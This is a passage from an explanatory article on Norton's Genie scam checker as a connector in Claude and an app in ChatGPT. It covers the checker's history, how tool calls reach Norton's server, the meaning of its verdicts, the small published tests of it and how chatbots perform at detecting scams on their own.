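# Norton's scam detection tool for ChatGPT and Claude

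## What did Norton launch, and what can it check?

Norton Genie is a program that checks whether a message, link or image is a scam. Norton, a brand best known for antivirus software, announced a version for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, on 4 March 2026 and one for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on 30 June 2026. In both chatbots, the user pastes in something doubtful, asks whether it is genuine, and gets an assessment from Norton's system without leaving the conversation.

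A scam is an attempt to trick someone into handing over money or sensitive information. In phishing, one type of scam, the scammer uses a message or website to pose as a trusted party, such as a bank or delivery firm, and obtain passwords, payment details or other data. Norton's *FAQ* on the Claude version gives the example of a text about a held package, with a $2.99 fee to pay through a shortened link. The sender of such a text is usually after the card number that the victim enters to pay this small fee.

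Genie is a separate service that ChatGPT and Claude each reach through an add-on. Anthropic calls such add-ons connectors. According to its *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, a connector lets Claude retrieve data from an outside service and take actions in it. OpenAI calls them apps, and its *Connected apps in ChatGPT* defines them in much the same way. The usual examples connect to services such as Google Drive and Slack, which hold the user's own files and messages. Norton's add-on is simpler because it needs only the suspicious material from the user.

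Norton built the scam detection tool, which works in Claude through a connector. The connector's directory entry, reproduced in the security company PromptArmor's *Norton Connector Risk*, gives the author as Norton, part of Gen Digital. Anthropic keeps the directory and checks what goes into it, but it does not run the servers behind other companies' connectors. According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, the developer decides which tools a connector offers and can change them at any time. Anthropic already had a connector directory in July 2025, along with a help page, *Browsing and Connecting to Tools from the Directory*. Some early coverage muddled who had built the tool and how new it was. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT and Claude just got a powerful new scam detector*, for example, credited Anthropic with "a massive upgrade" to Claude, delivered through a new Connectors feature.

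The checker was new only to Claude when *This new tool can let you ask Claude* (Hale, 2026) described it as new. ChatGPT users had already had it for almost four months, and Genie itself was nearly three years old. *Norton adds scam checks to Claude across all tiers* (Salivio, 2026) gives the order of the releases correctly.

Tom's Guide and Gizmodo's *Claude and ChatGPT Just Got a Scam Detector* (2026) date the ChatGPT version to February 2026, but the press release from Gen (2026) is dated 4 March. Norton's help pages may explain the difference. The document number on the ChatGPT page, Norton (2026), begins with what looks like a date stamp for 19 February, and the number on the Claude page begins with one for 15 June, about two weeks before the Claude launch. So Norton was probably preparing the ChatGPT version in February, and the app may have been in the directory for a few days before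 its announcement and public launch on 4 March.

### Genie before the chatbots

Norton belongs to Gen, a Nasdaq-listed company that also owns the antivirus brand Avast and the identity-protection brand LifeLock. Gen first released Genie on 25 July 2023, as a free early-access iPhone app and website for people in Australia, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Gen (2023), users uploaded a screenshot or pasted in the text of a message, and Genie gave an immediate opinion. They could then ask how it knew and what to do next. People now have nearly the same exchange in Claude or ChatGPT, so the 2026 launches mainly changed where it takes place.

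An Android version followed in September 2023, which Gen announced alongside its *Norton Consumer Cyber Safety Pulse Report* (2023). The general release came on 17 January 2024, with an advertising campaign fronted by the actor and writer Dan Levy. Gen's *Norton Partners with Award-Winning Creator Dan Levy* (2024) reports that Genie had scanned thousands of uploads over the previous month and judged nearly 45% of them to be scams. Those verdicts had no outside check, so the true share could be higher or lower. If the figure is roughly right, more than half of the uploads were not scams, so Genie has to be good at recognizing genuine messages as well as fraudulent ones.

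In 2025 Norton built Genie into its security subscriptions. Norton sold that version as "set it and forget it" protection, which works in the background. The chatbot versions do not work like that: somebody has to become suspicious first, and then ask. (The standalone app still exists too, and Norton offers it free on Apple's App Store.)

It is hard to tell how many people use Genie. Norton wrote in its 2025 announcement that "hundreds of millions" were engaging with it. A year later, when announcing the Claude version, Gen (2026) wrote that its scam detection supports "millions of people" across all of Gen's products. The second figure is safer to repeat, but neither is a count of people who check messages through a chatbot.

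In the headline of its March 2026 release, Gen called Genie "the world's first AI-powered scam detector", but the release contains nothing to support the claim. Gen's claims about Genie had grown over time. In July 2023, when a claim to be first would have been most natural, Gen made none and called Genie "a brand new innovation from Norton". In January 2024 it called Genie the "world's leading" scam detection app. In 2025 Norton made a narrower and more careful claim than the 2026 headline, describing Genie as the first app to use AI for real-time analysis of suspicious messages and images.

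Taken literally, the 2026 claim is false. Email providers were using machine learning to catch phishing long before 2023, and such a filter is an AI-powered scam detector in the ordinary sense. The 2025 wording might be true, but checking it would take a survey of the consumer apps on sale before July 2023, which Gen has not supplied.

### What a user can submit

Norton has published several lists of what Genie accepts in a chatbot, and they differ slightly. All of them include emails, text messages, links and images. Norton's article introducing the Claude version adds social media messages, chats from online marketplaces, and online offers. The Norton FAQ lists phone numbers and web domains, but Gen left them out of both press releases. Gen undersells the tool a little by omitting them, because many scams begin with a call or text from an unknown number and contain no link.

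Images are mostly screenshots, which are the easiest way to submit something from a phone. *Product showcase* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a reviewer's use of the Claude version on an iPhone. The reviewer sent Claude a screenshot of a text message straight from the Photos app and asked for an assessment with the Norton connector. The message was in Croatian, and Norton returned a full assessment, so the tool handled a language other than English in at least one case.

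Users can ask ordinary questions. Gen's examples for Claude include whether a text about a missed delivery is legitimate and whether an email threatening to suspend an account is real. Tom's Guide recommends more elaborate prompts and supplies ten ready-made ones, covering job offers, romance scams, QR codes and suspicious social media profiles, among other things. It warns that simply asking "Is this a scam?" won't be enough, although Gen tells ChatGPT users to start with almost exactly that question. The longer prompts may well produce fuller explanations, but Tom's Guide doesn't compare answers to short and long prompts, so it's unclear whether the longer ones change the verdict.

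Norton gives more advice about what to share than about how to word the request. It asks ChatGPT users to share the full message, with any links or attachments, and a separate guide suggests adding a clear description of what the sender wants done. The full message matters because a polite request from "the bank" to call back looks harmless until the reader gets to the line asking for a security code. But the same guide also suggests removing personal details that are irrelevant to the question before pasting anything in.

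The tool returns a verdict of safe, suspicious, malicious, or unknown (when Norton has too little data), along with reasons and suggested next steps, such as not replying or deleting the message.

The Claude connector has three tools, one of which checks for scams. Another gives general security guidance, such as what to do about possible malware when a computer behaves strangely, or a plain-language explanation of identity theft. The third helps users set up and troubleshoot Norton's own products. The Norton FAQ also invites users to ask which Norton products would protect them, so a person who came to check a text message can end up with a recommendation to buy something, though according to Norton's description, only if they ask for one.

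### Turning it on

To add Norton in Claude on a computer, the user opens Customize in the left-hand panel, selects Connectors, clicks the plus button, chooses to browse connectors, searches for Norton, adds it and clicks Connect. On a phone, the user starts from the settings. Norton then recommends setting the permission for the connector's interactive tools to "Always allow" so that checks run automatically. Users can set permissions for each tool separately, as Pogorelec notes, so a person can get scam checks without product advice.

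After this, the user just asks. Anthropic says Claude can use a connected service when it fits the request, even if the user doesn't name it. Naming Norton still makes sense because Claude can also give its own opinion on a suspicious email. A user who asks for Norton by name, as Pogorelec did, can be surer which of the two the opinion came from. Norton's result also appears in its own card within the conversation.

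In March, ChatGPT users connected the tool by clicking Apps in the left-hand panel, searching for Norton and clicking Connect. They then began their questions with "@Norton", as in "@Norton, is this a scam?" Most articles about the tool repeat these instructions, but one detail is now out of date. On 9 July 2026, nine days after the Claude launch, OpenAI moved its app directory into a new directory of plugins, according to *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?*, a guide from Composio, which sells software integrations. A plugin is a package that can hold one or more apps together with instructions for using them. Existing connections kept working, according to a guide to the change from Visla, a video-software company.

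So a new user can now look for Norton under Plugins in the sidebar, install it if ChatGPT shows that option, and click Connect if prompted. Very old versions of the phone app may still show Apps instead. Typing "@" is no longer essential. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, installed plugins run automatically when they are relevant to a request, and users can type "@" to choose one directly.

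Apart from the menus, availability seems not to have changed since July. Tom's Guide's *5 ChatGPT plugins that are a must-have*, a list of anti-scam plugins from 27 October 2026, put Norton first. Pogorelec published an account of the working Claude connector on 27 November.

### Plans and price

The Claude version works on every plan, including free ones, and needs no Norton account. A year earlier, in July 2025, Anthropic restricted connectors of this kind to paying customers. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, though, an owner of the organization's account has to enable a connector before anyone else can use it.

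For ChatGPT, Gen listed the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans at launch, "where apps are supported". OpenAI now opens the plugin directory to all plans, but says a plugin's availability may depend on the user's region, plan or workspace. An administrator can also switch a plugin off in a managed workspace. Gen promised in March that anyone using ChatGPT could use the app, and Gen's set-up steps don't include a Norton sign-in.

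Gizmodo reports that neither version costs anything on top of the chatbot plan. Neither requires a Norton subscription, though Gizmodo's article could give that impression. It lists subscription prices, from $2.50 a month for antivirus on one device to $4.17 for a five-device package with extras such as a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic), and calls the connector an easy addition for existing subscribers. Gizmodo may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. Free users might still run into usage limits. OpenAI warns that using an app may count toward the limits of a ChatGPT plan, and that the app's provider may set limits too.

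## What happens between the question and the verdict?

Suppose a user pastes the held-package text from Norton's FAQ, with its $2.99 fee and shortened bit.ly link, into Claude and asks whether it is a scam. If the tool works, a card with Norton's verdict soon appears in the conversation, and Claude adds its own remarks. Two AI systems, Claude and Norton's Genie, have looked at the message using different information, so it matters which one produced each part of the answer.

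### From the chat to Norton's server

Claude connects to Norton through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a chatbot find and use an outside service's tools. Apps in ChatGPT use the same standard. A tool is a single job the service can do, such as checking a message. To start the job, the chatbot sends a request, known as a tool call, that includes any data the job needs.

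*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol standard, describes how a chatbot's app uses a server's tools. The app first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a specification of the data it takes. When a user later asks a question, the language model compares it with the descriptions and picks a tool, or none. The app sends the call, the server does the work, and the app passes the result back to the model, which can then use it in its answer. In the standard's example, the call contains the name of a weather tool and "New York", and the result is a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. A scam check has the same form, with a suspicious message in place of the city.

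The technical names of the connector's three tools, according to PromptArmor, are cybersafety_scam_check, cybersafety_threat_advisor and product_kb_support. (PromptArmor lists four more items beneath them, such as "message" and "troubleshooting", but Pogorelec found only three tools in the app, so the others are probably stray words from the descriptions.)

The held-package text belongs with the scam check. The model is more likely to choose the threat advisor for someone who has already paid the $2.99 and wants to know what to do now. According to Pogorelec, the advisor also recommends how to respond to an incident. Because the model makes the choice, the wording of the question can matter. "Is this text a scam?" should lead to a verdict on the text. "Are texts about package fees usually scams?" might well go to the threat advisor, which would give the user general advice instead of a verdict.

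The model may also answer without calling Norton, and an answer with no Norton card is probably Claude's alone. According to Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps*, if two connected apps fit the request, Claude shows both and lets the user pick. This could happen to someone who has connected both Norton and the similar scam checker from the security company Malwarebytes.

If the user has set the scam check to "Always allow", as Norton recommends, Claude sends the request immediately. On the "Ask" setting, it waits for the user to approve the request first.

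The connector's software runs on Norton's server, not on the user's phone or computer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, these requests come from Anthropic's own network, so the text travels from the user to Anthropic and then to Norton. Anthropic gives an outside service five minutes to answer, enough time to open a few web pages. In practice the wait seems short. In Tom's Guide's *I thought this credit card alert was real*, a trial of the ChatGPT version, one result came back within seconds.

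The exact contents of the call are hard to see from outside. The model fills it in, so Norton receives only what the chatbot passes on, which may be less than the user put into the chat. If Claude leaves out the message's wording or the link, Genie can't check that part.

Norton's help pages don't specify what the scam check takes as input. The chatbot might send Norton a screenshot as an image, or it might read the text from the screenshot and send that. Chatbots can do the second. When Pogorelec gave Claude a screenshot of a text message with the Malwarebytes connector on, Claude asked permission to check the sender's phone number, which it must have copied from the image. If Norton's connector works the same way, one wrong character in a copied web address would make Genie check the wrong site, or none. The MCP standard advises apps to show users the contents of a call before sending it,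 so anyone who leaves the permission on "Ask" may be able to see what the chatbot copied.

### Reading the message and following the link

One of the two kinds of analysis Norton describes looks at wording. Gen's press release mentions language patterns, urgency, impersonation attempts, requests for sensitive information and "social engineering tactics", which means manipulating people into acting against their own interests. The FAQ adds intent, presumably what the sender is trying to get the reader to do.

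Pogorelec submitted a message that had most of these. It claimed to come from Croatia's Ministry of the Interior, cited legal provisions, and threatened further consequences over an unpaid speeding fine. Norton's explanation listed the government impersonation, official-sounding language, references to legislation and escalating urgency, all of which a wary reader could have found in the text.

The held-package text has far fewer signs of a scam. It sets no deadline and doesn't ask for a password, and a real carrier collecting a customs charge might send a similar message. The evidence against it is mostly missing details, such as a carrier's name or a tracking number, along with the request to pay through a link that hides where it leads. Norton uses the text only as a sample question and doesn't give Genie's verdict on it.

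Link analysis probably contributes more here. A shortening service such as Bitly stores a long web address and forwards anyone who opens the short one. A checker can learn almost nothing from the "bit.ly" at the front, because honest and dishonest senders use the same service. According to Norton's article on the Claude version, the connector can expand the short link and follow any redirects (automatic jumps from one address to another) to find its final destination. Gizmodo gives the example of a short link that redirects three times before it reaches a malicious page.

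Norton then weighs the destination site's reputation, the history of its domain, the sentiment of its reviews, and known signs of a scam. It doesn't define these further. Domain history normally means when someone registered the domain and what has happened to it since, and a parcel company whose website is nine days old is suspicious. Reviews are more useful for judging an online shop, because a page that exists only to collect card numbers from people paying $2.99 will hardly have any. For the package text, the site's age and any earlier reports about it ought to matter more, although Norton hasn't described how it would handle this case.

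A message's wording and link can reveal more together than separately. Another example in the FAQ is an email about overpaid taxes with a link to a site called secure-bankverify. Either could be legitimate on its own, but a tax office has no obvious reason to send people to a bank-verification page on somebody else's domain. A checker can detect the mismatch only if it has both the email and the link. Norton makes a similar argument for the ChatGPT version, which it says can spot scam patterns that simple link scanners might miss. That is plausible, but Norton's pages on the tool include no tests of whether the link data makes the tool's verdicts more accurate than a chatbot's own.

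Often only one of the two analyses is possible. If someone pastes in only a web address, Genie has no message to read, and if a text only asks for a reply, there is no link to follow. Norton also can't always open the links it gets. A screenshot in Gizmodo's article shows Norton unable to fetch a Facebook link because Facebook blocks automated access. Norton could still look up Facebook's domain, but that domain is genuine, and its good reputation doesn't show whether the person behind a particular page or post is honest.

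### Safe, suspicious, malicious, unknown

Norton has described the possible verdicts in two ways. In the press release, Gen promises to determine whether something "looks safe, risky, or like a scam", and Norton's help page for ChatGPT uses the same words. The FAQ for Claude defines a different set of verdicts.

| Rating in the FAQ | What it means, according to Norton |
|---|---|
| Safe | The item is legitimate and safe to proceed with |
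| Malicious or suspicious | The item is malicious and unsafe to visit or interact with |
| Unknown | Norton has too little data to analyze the item, and recommends not visiting or interacting with it |

The FAQ gives "malicious" and "suspicious" a single definition, so a user who gets "suspicious" has no official basis for treating it as the milder of the two. Norton may intend "suspicious" to match the press release's "risky", and "malicious" to match "like a scam". The press release has no equivalent of "unknown".

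The cards reviewers saw contain more than either list. Pogorelec's showed a classification, a confidence level, a diagnosis, a detailed explanation and recommendations, and the results also included suggested follow-up questions. The classification can include the type of scam. The tool classified the fake speeding fine as an extortion scam with high confidence. When Tom's Guide tested it in ChatGPT, the tool classified an email about a declined payment as phishing and another email as a gambling scam, both with "high confidence".

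Norton's FAQ doesn't mention confidence levels. In a well-calibrated system, verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Norton gives a word instead of a number and has published no record of results to compare it with. It is safest to read "high confidence" as meaning that Genie found strong signs pointing one way, not as a measured success rate.

A "safe" verdict also means a little less than the FAQ suggests, because it can come with a warning. Pogorelec submitted a Black Friday email offering 40% off subscriptions to a password manager, and Norton rated it safe with high confidence, citing its standard marketing language and the absence of suspicious urgency or requests for sensitive information. The card still included advice to check the offer on the company's official website instead of clicking the buttons in the email. Tom's Guide tried a genuine email about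 a music festival, which Norton judged legitimate while still recommending caution. This advice is sensible and limits the damage if Norton is wrong, but users can't tell from the recommendations alone whether Norton considers a message genuine.

### What to do with "unknown"

An "unknown" verdict means that Norton lacked the data for a judgment, not that the item falls halfway between safe and suspicious. The chance of a scam stays roughly what it was before the user asked. That chance is not small, since people mostly ask about messages that already bother them. Norton's advice to leave an unknown item alone is therefore reasonable, and in practice it is the same as its advice for a malicious one.

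The Tom's Guide reviewer got this verdict for a screenshot of a text asking whether they were looking for a part-time job. Norton suggested a follow-up question and urged caution with unsolicited job offers. The reviewer called the test "a dud" and complained of being no further along, but later concluded that the screenshot hadn't contained enough information. The complaint seems fair. Under the FAQ's rule, the reviewer should not reply to the text, but somebody looking at a card in the middle of a chat is unlikely to have read the FAQ.

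The held-package text could easily come back "unknown" too. The scammer might have taken the page down already, the site might block Norton's visit, or it might be too new to have any history. It then helps to check the claim without touching the link. In Pogorelec's trial of the Malwarebytes connector, two delivery updates that appeared to come from IKEA both came back "Unknown", but the scan also showed that one of the shortened links led toward an IKEA order page, while the other was offline. That gave Pogorelec something to look up in IKEA's own app. Someone who gets the held-package text can likewise open the carrier's app, or type in its web address, and see whether it asks for any fee. For the speeding fine, Norton similarly recommended checking the ministry's official website for outstanding fines.

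An "unknown" verdict also differs from a failed check, because it means the check finished without reaching a conclusion. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can mark a result as an error, for instance because a service it depends on is down or the data arrived in the wrong format. The model can then correct the request and try again. Repeating the same request is unlikely to change an "unknown", but adding material might. A person who submitted a cropped screenshot could try the full text, with the sender's number and the link.

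### Norton's card and the chatbot's own words

Tools used to return mainly text and data, which the chatbot then put into its own words. In January 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a tool supply a small interactive display as well. Claude and ChatGPT both support this, and show the display in an isolated frame inside the conversation. Norton's card very likely works this way, because the FAQ lists the connector's permissions under "Interactive tools", and Anthropic uses "interactive" for connectors that can show live displays in a chat. If so, Claude doesn't reword the text Norton puts on the card.

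The model also receives a result and can write about it below the card, but it doesn't necessarily receive everything the card shows. OpenAI's developer reference distinguishes between structured data, which the model reads verbatim, and other data that goes only to the display. If a ChatGPT user asks about a detail on the card, the model may therefore not have it. OpenAI's design guidelines call for only a short follow-up after a display, with suggestions or next steps and no repetition of the card. A developer who quoted that guideline in the OpenAI forum thread *Control message after app tool call* found that the follow-up is "often anything but short". A hurried reader could easily mistake ChatGPT's opinion in a long follow-up for Norton's.

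The scam detector and the assistant can disagree. In Pogorelec's Malwarebytes trial, which again used a text about an unpaid speeding fine in the name of Croatia's interior ministry, Malwarebytes returned "Unknown" for the sender's phone number. Claude called the message a likely scam, citing the number's Philippine country code and the pressure to act. Malwarebytes had judged a phone number and Claude the whole message, so the two results didn't really contradict each other. Norton's Genie also reads the wording, so it and the assistant can reach opposite conclusions on the same question.

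Suppose the user mentioned earlier in the chat that they were waiting for a parcel from abroad. Claude might then find a text requesting a $2.99 customs fee believable. Norton says that it receives only what the user shares when calling on it, not the wider chat history, so Genie would have only an anonymous request for money. Claude's extra information doesn't necessarily make it right, because scammers send these texts in bulk and some are bound to reach people who are expecting a parcel. In other cases, Genie may have more information. It may have followed the short link to a site registered last week, while Claude has only the pasted text. Claude should then defer to Genie, and it probably will if the result includes the reason, but a bare label would give it less evidence.

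A chatbot can also misreport a correct verdict. "Suspicious" might become "probably fine, but be careful", or a "safe" verdict might sound like a guarantee. Users can avoid this by reading the card itself.

For the package text, a warning from either system is reason enough not to pay, because checking a false alarm in the carrier's app takes a couple of minutes, while a missed scam can expose the user's card number. False alarms can do more harm with other messages. Someone who ignores a genuine job offer because one of two systems flagged it has lost a real opportunity, and people who heed every warning from both systems will get more false alarms than people who consult one.

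### What Norton has not published

Norton has explained what Genie looks at but has given few details of how it reaches a verdict, and hasn't identified the model. "AI-powered" could mean a fairly simple program trained on labeled examples of scams, a large language model like Claude, or some combination. The type of model affects how much Genie's verdict adds to the chatbot's own. If Genie reads messages with a language model similar to the chatbot's, the two are likely to judge the same wording the same way, so their agreement on it adds little. Norton's main contribution would then be its link data.

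Norton hasn't published its thresholds either, so it's unclear how suspicious a message must look before Genie warns about it. If mild doubts are enough, Genie will miss fewer scams but flag more genuine messages. Requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect. It's also unclear how Genie weighs a message's wording against its link when only one of them looks suspicious. The package text may be an example, with mild wording and a link that could lead anywhere. Another would be an alarming message from "the bank" whose link really does go to the bank.

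Norton has a decent reason to keep thresholds and weights private, since scammers could use them to write messages that just pass. That reason doesn't apply to error rates. If Norton announced that Genie misses three scams in a hundred, scammers wouldn't learn how to write one that it misses. Neither the press release for the Claude version nor the FAQ gives a rate of missed scams or false alarms.

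Anthropic states on its directory page for the rival Malwarebytes connector that it cannot verify that developers' tools "will work as intended", and it advises people to use connectors only from developers they trust.

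## How has the Norton tool done in published tests?

Norton's error rates are not available, so the evidence comes from people who have tried Genie. Two reviewers have reported individual results for the chatbot versions, covering seven messages in all. If the reviewers identified the messages correctly, the tool was right about six and returned "unknown" for the other.

### The seven messages

Tom's Guide tried the ChatGPT version on four messages that its reviewer had received. The most dangerous was probably an email about a declined payment, which was easy to believe because the reviewer had recently updated a credit card. Norton explained that the sender was using a supposed problem with a cloud subscription to get payment details. Another email, from somebody called Mark, hinted at easy money for anyone who followed a link. The genuine message, the line-up for the Lollapalooza music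 festival, had landed in the reviewer's spam folder, so Norton seems to have classified it more accurately than the spam filter did.

Pogorelec, who writes for the security news site Help Net Security, tested Norton in Claude on the speeding-fine text, the Black Friday email, and a cloud storage renewal notice. Norton classified the renewal notice as phishing, according to CyberSec24's *Norton Adds Free Scam Checks to Claude* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the review. The available information didn't prove that the notice was malicious, so Norton advised checking the subscription through the provider's official app or website. CyberSec24 doesn't give a confidence level.

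| Message | Tester and chatbot | What the tester took it to be | Norton's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text offering a part-time job | Tom's Guide, ChatGPT | Spam or a scam | Unknown |
| Email about a declined payment | Tom's Guide, ChatGPT | Scam | Phishing, high confidence |
| Email from "Mark" about easy money | Tom's Guide, ChatGPT | Scam | Gambling scam, high confidence |
| Festival line-up email | Tom's Guide, ChatGPT | Genuine | Legitimate, with advice to be cautious |
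| Croatian text about an unpaid speeding fine | Pogorelec, Claude | Scam | Extortion scam, high confidence |
| Black Friday email from a password manager | Pogorelec, Claude | Genuine | Safe, high confidence, with advice to use the official website |
| Cloud storage renewal notice | Pogorelec, Claude | Suspicious, probably phishing | Phishing (confidence not reported) |

There is little doubt about the third column for the festival email and the speeding fine. Subscription notices are harder to judge, because real companies send them too, and a payment can easily fail after someone changes cards. Tom's Guide marked Norton's answer on the declined payment "Correct" without describing any check with the cloud provider. The email was probably a scam, but if it wasn't, Tom's Guide counted a confident false alarm as a correct answer.

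Norton's tool called the renewal notice phishing without proof but gave no firm verdict on the job text, most likely because the notice contained more signs of a scam. CyberSec24 lists vague branding and claims that a service will be interrupted among the warning signs in Pogorelec's tests. The job text, a bare question about part-time work, had neither.

Reviewers submitted at least four of the seven messages as screenshots. A screenshot of an email shows the words on a button but usually not the web address behind it, so Norton may have had no link to check in several of these tests. This fits its reasons for passing the Black Friday email, which were all about the wording. If a scammer copied that email and pointed the button at a fake shop, a screenshot of the copy would look the same. The reviews therefore mostly tested how well Norton reads a message and provide little evidence about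 its link analysis.

### How much can seven messages show?

A checker that gets one message in four wrong would still judge six messages correctly about 18% of the time (0.75^6). Six correct answers are therefore not enough to show that a checker is reliable.

If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For ten trials without an error, this gives a bound of 30%, slightly above the exact figure of 26% because the approximation is less accurate when *n* is small. To bring the bound down to 1%, a tester would need about 300 messages without an error.

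Missed scams and false alarms need separate counts, which makes the samples even smaller. Norton gave a definite verdict on four apparent scams and flagged all four, so the exact upper bound on its rate of missed scams is 53%. It judged both genuine messages correctly, so the upper bound on its rate of false alarms is 78%. If the job text was also a scam, and "unknown" counts as a miss, then Norton missed one of five scams and the upper bound on misses is 66%. These bounds don't mean that Genie is likely to be that bad. The reviews would look much the same whether its true error rates were 2% or 40%.

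Even these bounds are generous, for reasons that no formula can correct. They assume that the reviewers drew messages at random from everything people might ask about, but the reviewers picked examples to illustrate an article, and the Tom's Guide reviewer admits that the email from Mark wouldn't have fooled them. Two of the seven messages were about trouble with a cloud subscription, so the second adds less evidence than an unrelated scam would have. Norton may also have changed the tool between the two reviews.

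Neither article tried to find Norton's weak spots. Help Net Security calls its piece a "product showcase". The Tom's Guide reviewer has "always been a fan of Norton" and hoped the tool would be as good as claimed, and the article promotes Norton 360 Deluxe, a Norton security subscription. Nothing suggests that either reviewer misreported a result, but a skeptic would probably have chosen harder messages and also asked the chatbot about them without Norton. The closest thing to a comparison is Pogorelec's trial of the Malwarebytes connector on a speeding-fine text earlier in November.

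### A miss in the standalone app

An older Techlicious review of the standalone Genie app found it particularly effective on fake delivery notices, gift card offers, account-access alerts and messages from hiring services. But it missed texts like "Are you free for coffee?" In these, the scammer poses as a friend, a colleague or someone who has the wrong number, and at first wants only a reply.

Genie's mistake is understandable because the text contains no link or request for money, and a checker that flagged it would also have to flag many real invitations. "Unknown" would be the best answer, which Norton returned for the equally sparse job text in ChatGPT. AI in general can detect job scams. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), a ChatGPT model without Norton classified 178 of 188 correctly.

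Techlicious doesn't give the number of messages behind its judgment, so its findings can't go into the table or the calculation. The same is true of a review by FutureFive, a New Zealand technology news site. It tried the Genie assistant inside Norton 360 Advanced and found its responses fast and clear, which doesn't show that they were correct.

### A laboratory test without public results

The laboratory Artifact Security has planned a much better test. Its *Scam & Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) describes how it would compare scam protection from Gen, McAfee, Bitdefender, Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and F-Secure. Gen's entry is "Norton 360 Advanced; Genie Scam Protection". The scams include fake job offers, investment schemes, romance scams, tech support scams, deepfake impersonations, fraudulent shops, and pages that trick people into running harmful commands on their own computers.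 Artifact Security planned to use real samples and scenarios modeled on them, all centered on English-language material.

The plan was for testing to end on 27 February 2026 and for the final report to follow on 16 March, but the results don't seem to be public. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which sets standards for this kind of testing, keeps a page on each registered test. AMTSO at one point gave this test's publication date as 6 May, but its *Artifact Security Scam and Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026) lists 22 July. That page lacks the laboratory statement and compliance report that appear on the page for a finished test, such as AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

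If the results are published, they will measure each company's combined protection, because Artifact Security installs every layer a company offers, including the security program, browser extension and email or text-message integration, and may combine several products. A good score for Gen could therefore come more from Norton's browser protection than from Genie. The test plan doesn't mention the chatbot versions, and Gen announced the ChatGPT version after testing was due to end. Companies can opt out of publication, and the laboratory may drop a scenario if they object to it. Artifact Security pays for the test but sells companies the right to use its reports and awards.

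Results may be lacking partly because testers are still working out how to test scam checkers. AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines*, which advise on running such tests without bias, came out only in 2026. A Gen employee contributed to them, so Gen presumably knows what a sound test of Genie would involve.

Two of Gen's competitors have paid AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, to test their scam detectors. The laboratory's list, *Single Product Tests and Reviews*, includes a 2025 test of McAfee's Scam Detector and a 2026 test of Trend Micro's ScamCheck. A company can choose when to commission a test, which is a weakness, but a commissioned test of Genie would still be more informative than seven messages. Genie doesn't seem to have had one, and no consumer organization appears to have tested it either.

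Norton Safe Web is a browser extension that warns people about dangerous websites. *ReDence* (2026), an academic paper that presents a system for finding scam websites, tested Safe Web on 4,042 sites that the system had identified. Safe Web initially detected only 20.1% of them, though this was the best result among the four protection systems compared. The figure doesn't apply to Genie, which reads the message as well as checking the link, but it is a reason not to assume that Norton's good reputation in antivirus testing extends to detecting scams.

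### What the certifications cover

Gen's July 2023 announcement of the first version of Genie ended with a paragraph saying that independent organizations including AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs certify Norton's products and services. This is true of Norton's products in general, but it almost certainly didn't refer to Genie, which Gen was releasing that same day.

All three laboratories mainly test Norton's security software. AV-TEST scores Norton 360 on protection, performance and usability, and gave it the maximum six points in each category in June 2026. The usability score largely reflects whether a program leaves harmless software alone. AV-TEST also gave Norton 360 two of its 2025 awards for error-free detection of harmless and dangerous files. A scam text about a held package isn't a file, so an antivirus program could earn perfect marks in these tests without being able to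 read such a message.

AV-Comparatives and SE Labs have run similar tests. AV-Comparatives lists tests of Norton's malware protection, its false alarms and its effect on a computer's performance. Norton and six other products received the top award level in its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026). SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) is a little more relevant because it exposed products to live threats from email and the web, as well as to targeted attacks, but it too measured whether security software detected or stopped an attack. No one gave Genie a suspicious message and recorded its verdict in any of these tests.

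Norton's *AI for good*, an article about Genie and scam detection, displays an AV-Comparatives badge ("Consumer Security Innovator", 2025) and an AV-TEST badge ("Top Rated Product", 2026) near the top. Both are general awards, but a reader could easily assume they are for scam detection.

The certification most relevant to scams is AV-Comparatives' *Fake-Shops Detection Certification 2025* (2025), which covers Norton 360 Deluxe on Windows. The laboratory used 500 test cases, and to pass, a product had to detect at least 80% of the fake shops without any false alarms. The test does measure protection against scams, and its sample is large enough to be informative, but a product could pass while missing one fake shop in five. If Genie uses the same website data, the result is mildly encouraging for someone who pastes in a link to an online shop. It doesn't apply to the job text or to any other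 message without a link.

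## How well do chatbots detect scams on their own?

ChatGPT and Claude will judge a suspicious message without Norton's help, and researchers have tested chatbots on this task much more thoroughly than anyone has tested Genie. If a chatbot is nearly always right on its own, there is little for the Norton tool to improve. But published results vary so widely that the details of each test matter as much as its headline figure.

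### Counting the errors

Suppose a checker looks at 100 messages, of which 20 are scams. It flags 30 messages, of which 18 are scams and 12 are genuine. Its recall, the share of scams that it flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are scams, is 18 out of 30, or 60%. It misses the other two scams, a miss rate of 10%, and raises false alarms on 12 of the 80 genuine messages, a false alarm rate of 15%.

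Any one of these numbers can be misleading on its own. A program that called every message a scam would have perfect recall but be useless. Overall accuracy isn't a much better guide. The checker in the example judged 86 of the 100 messages correctly, but a program that called every message safe would get 80 right without detecting any scams.

### Scam, clean or uncertain

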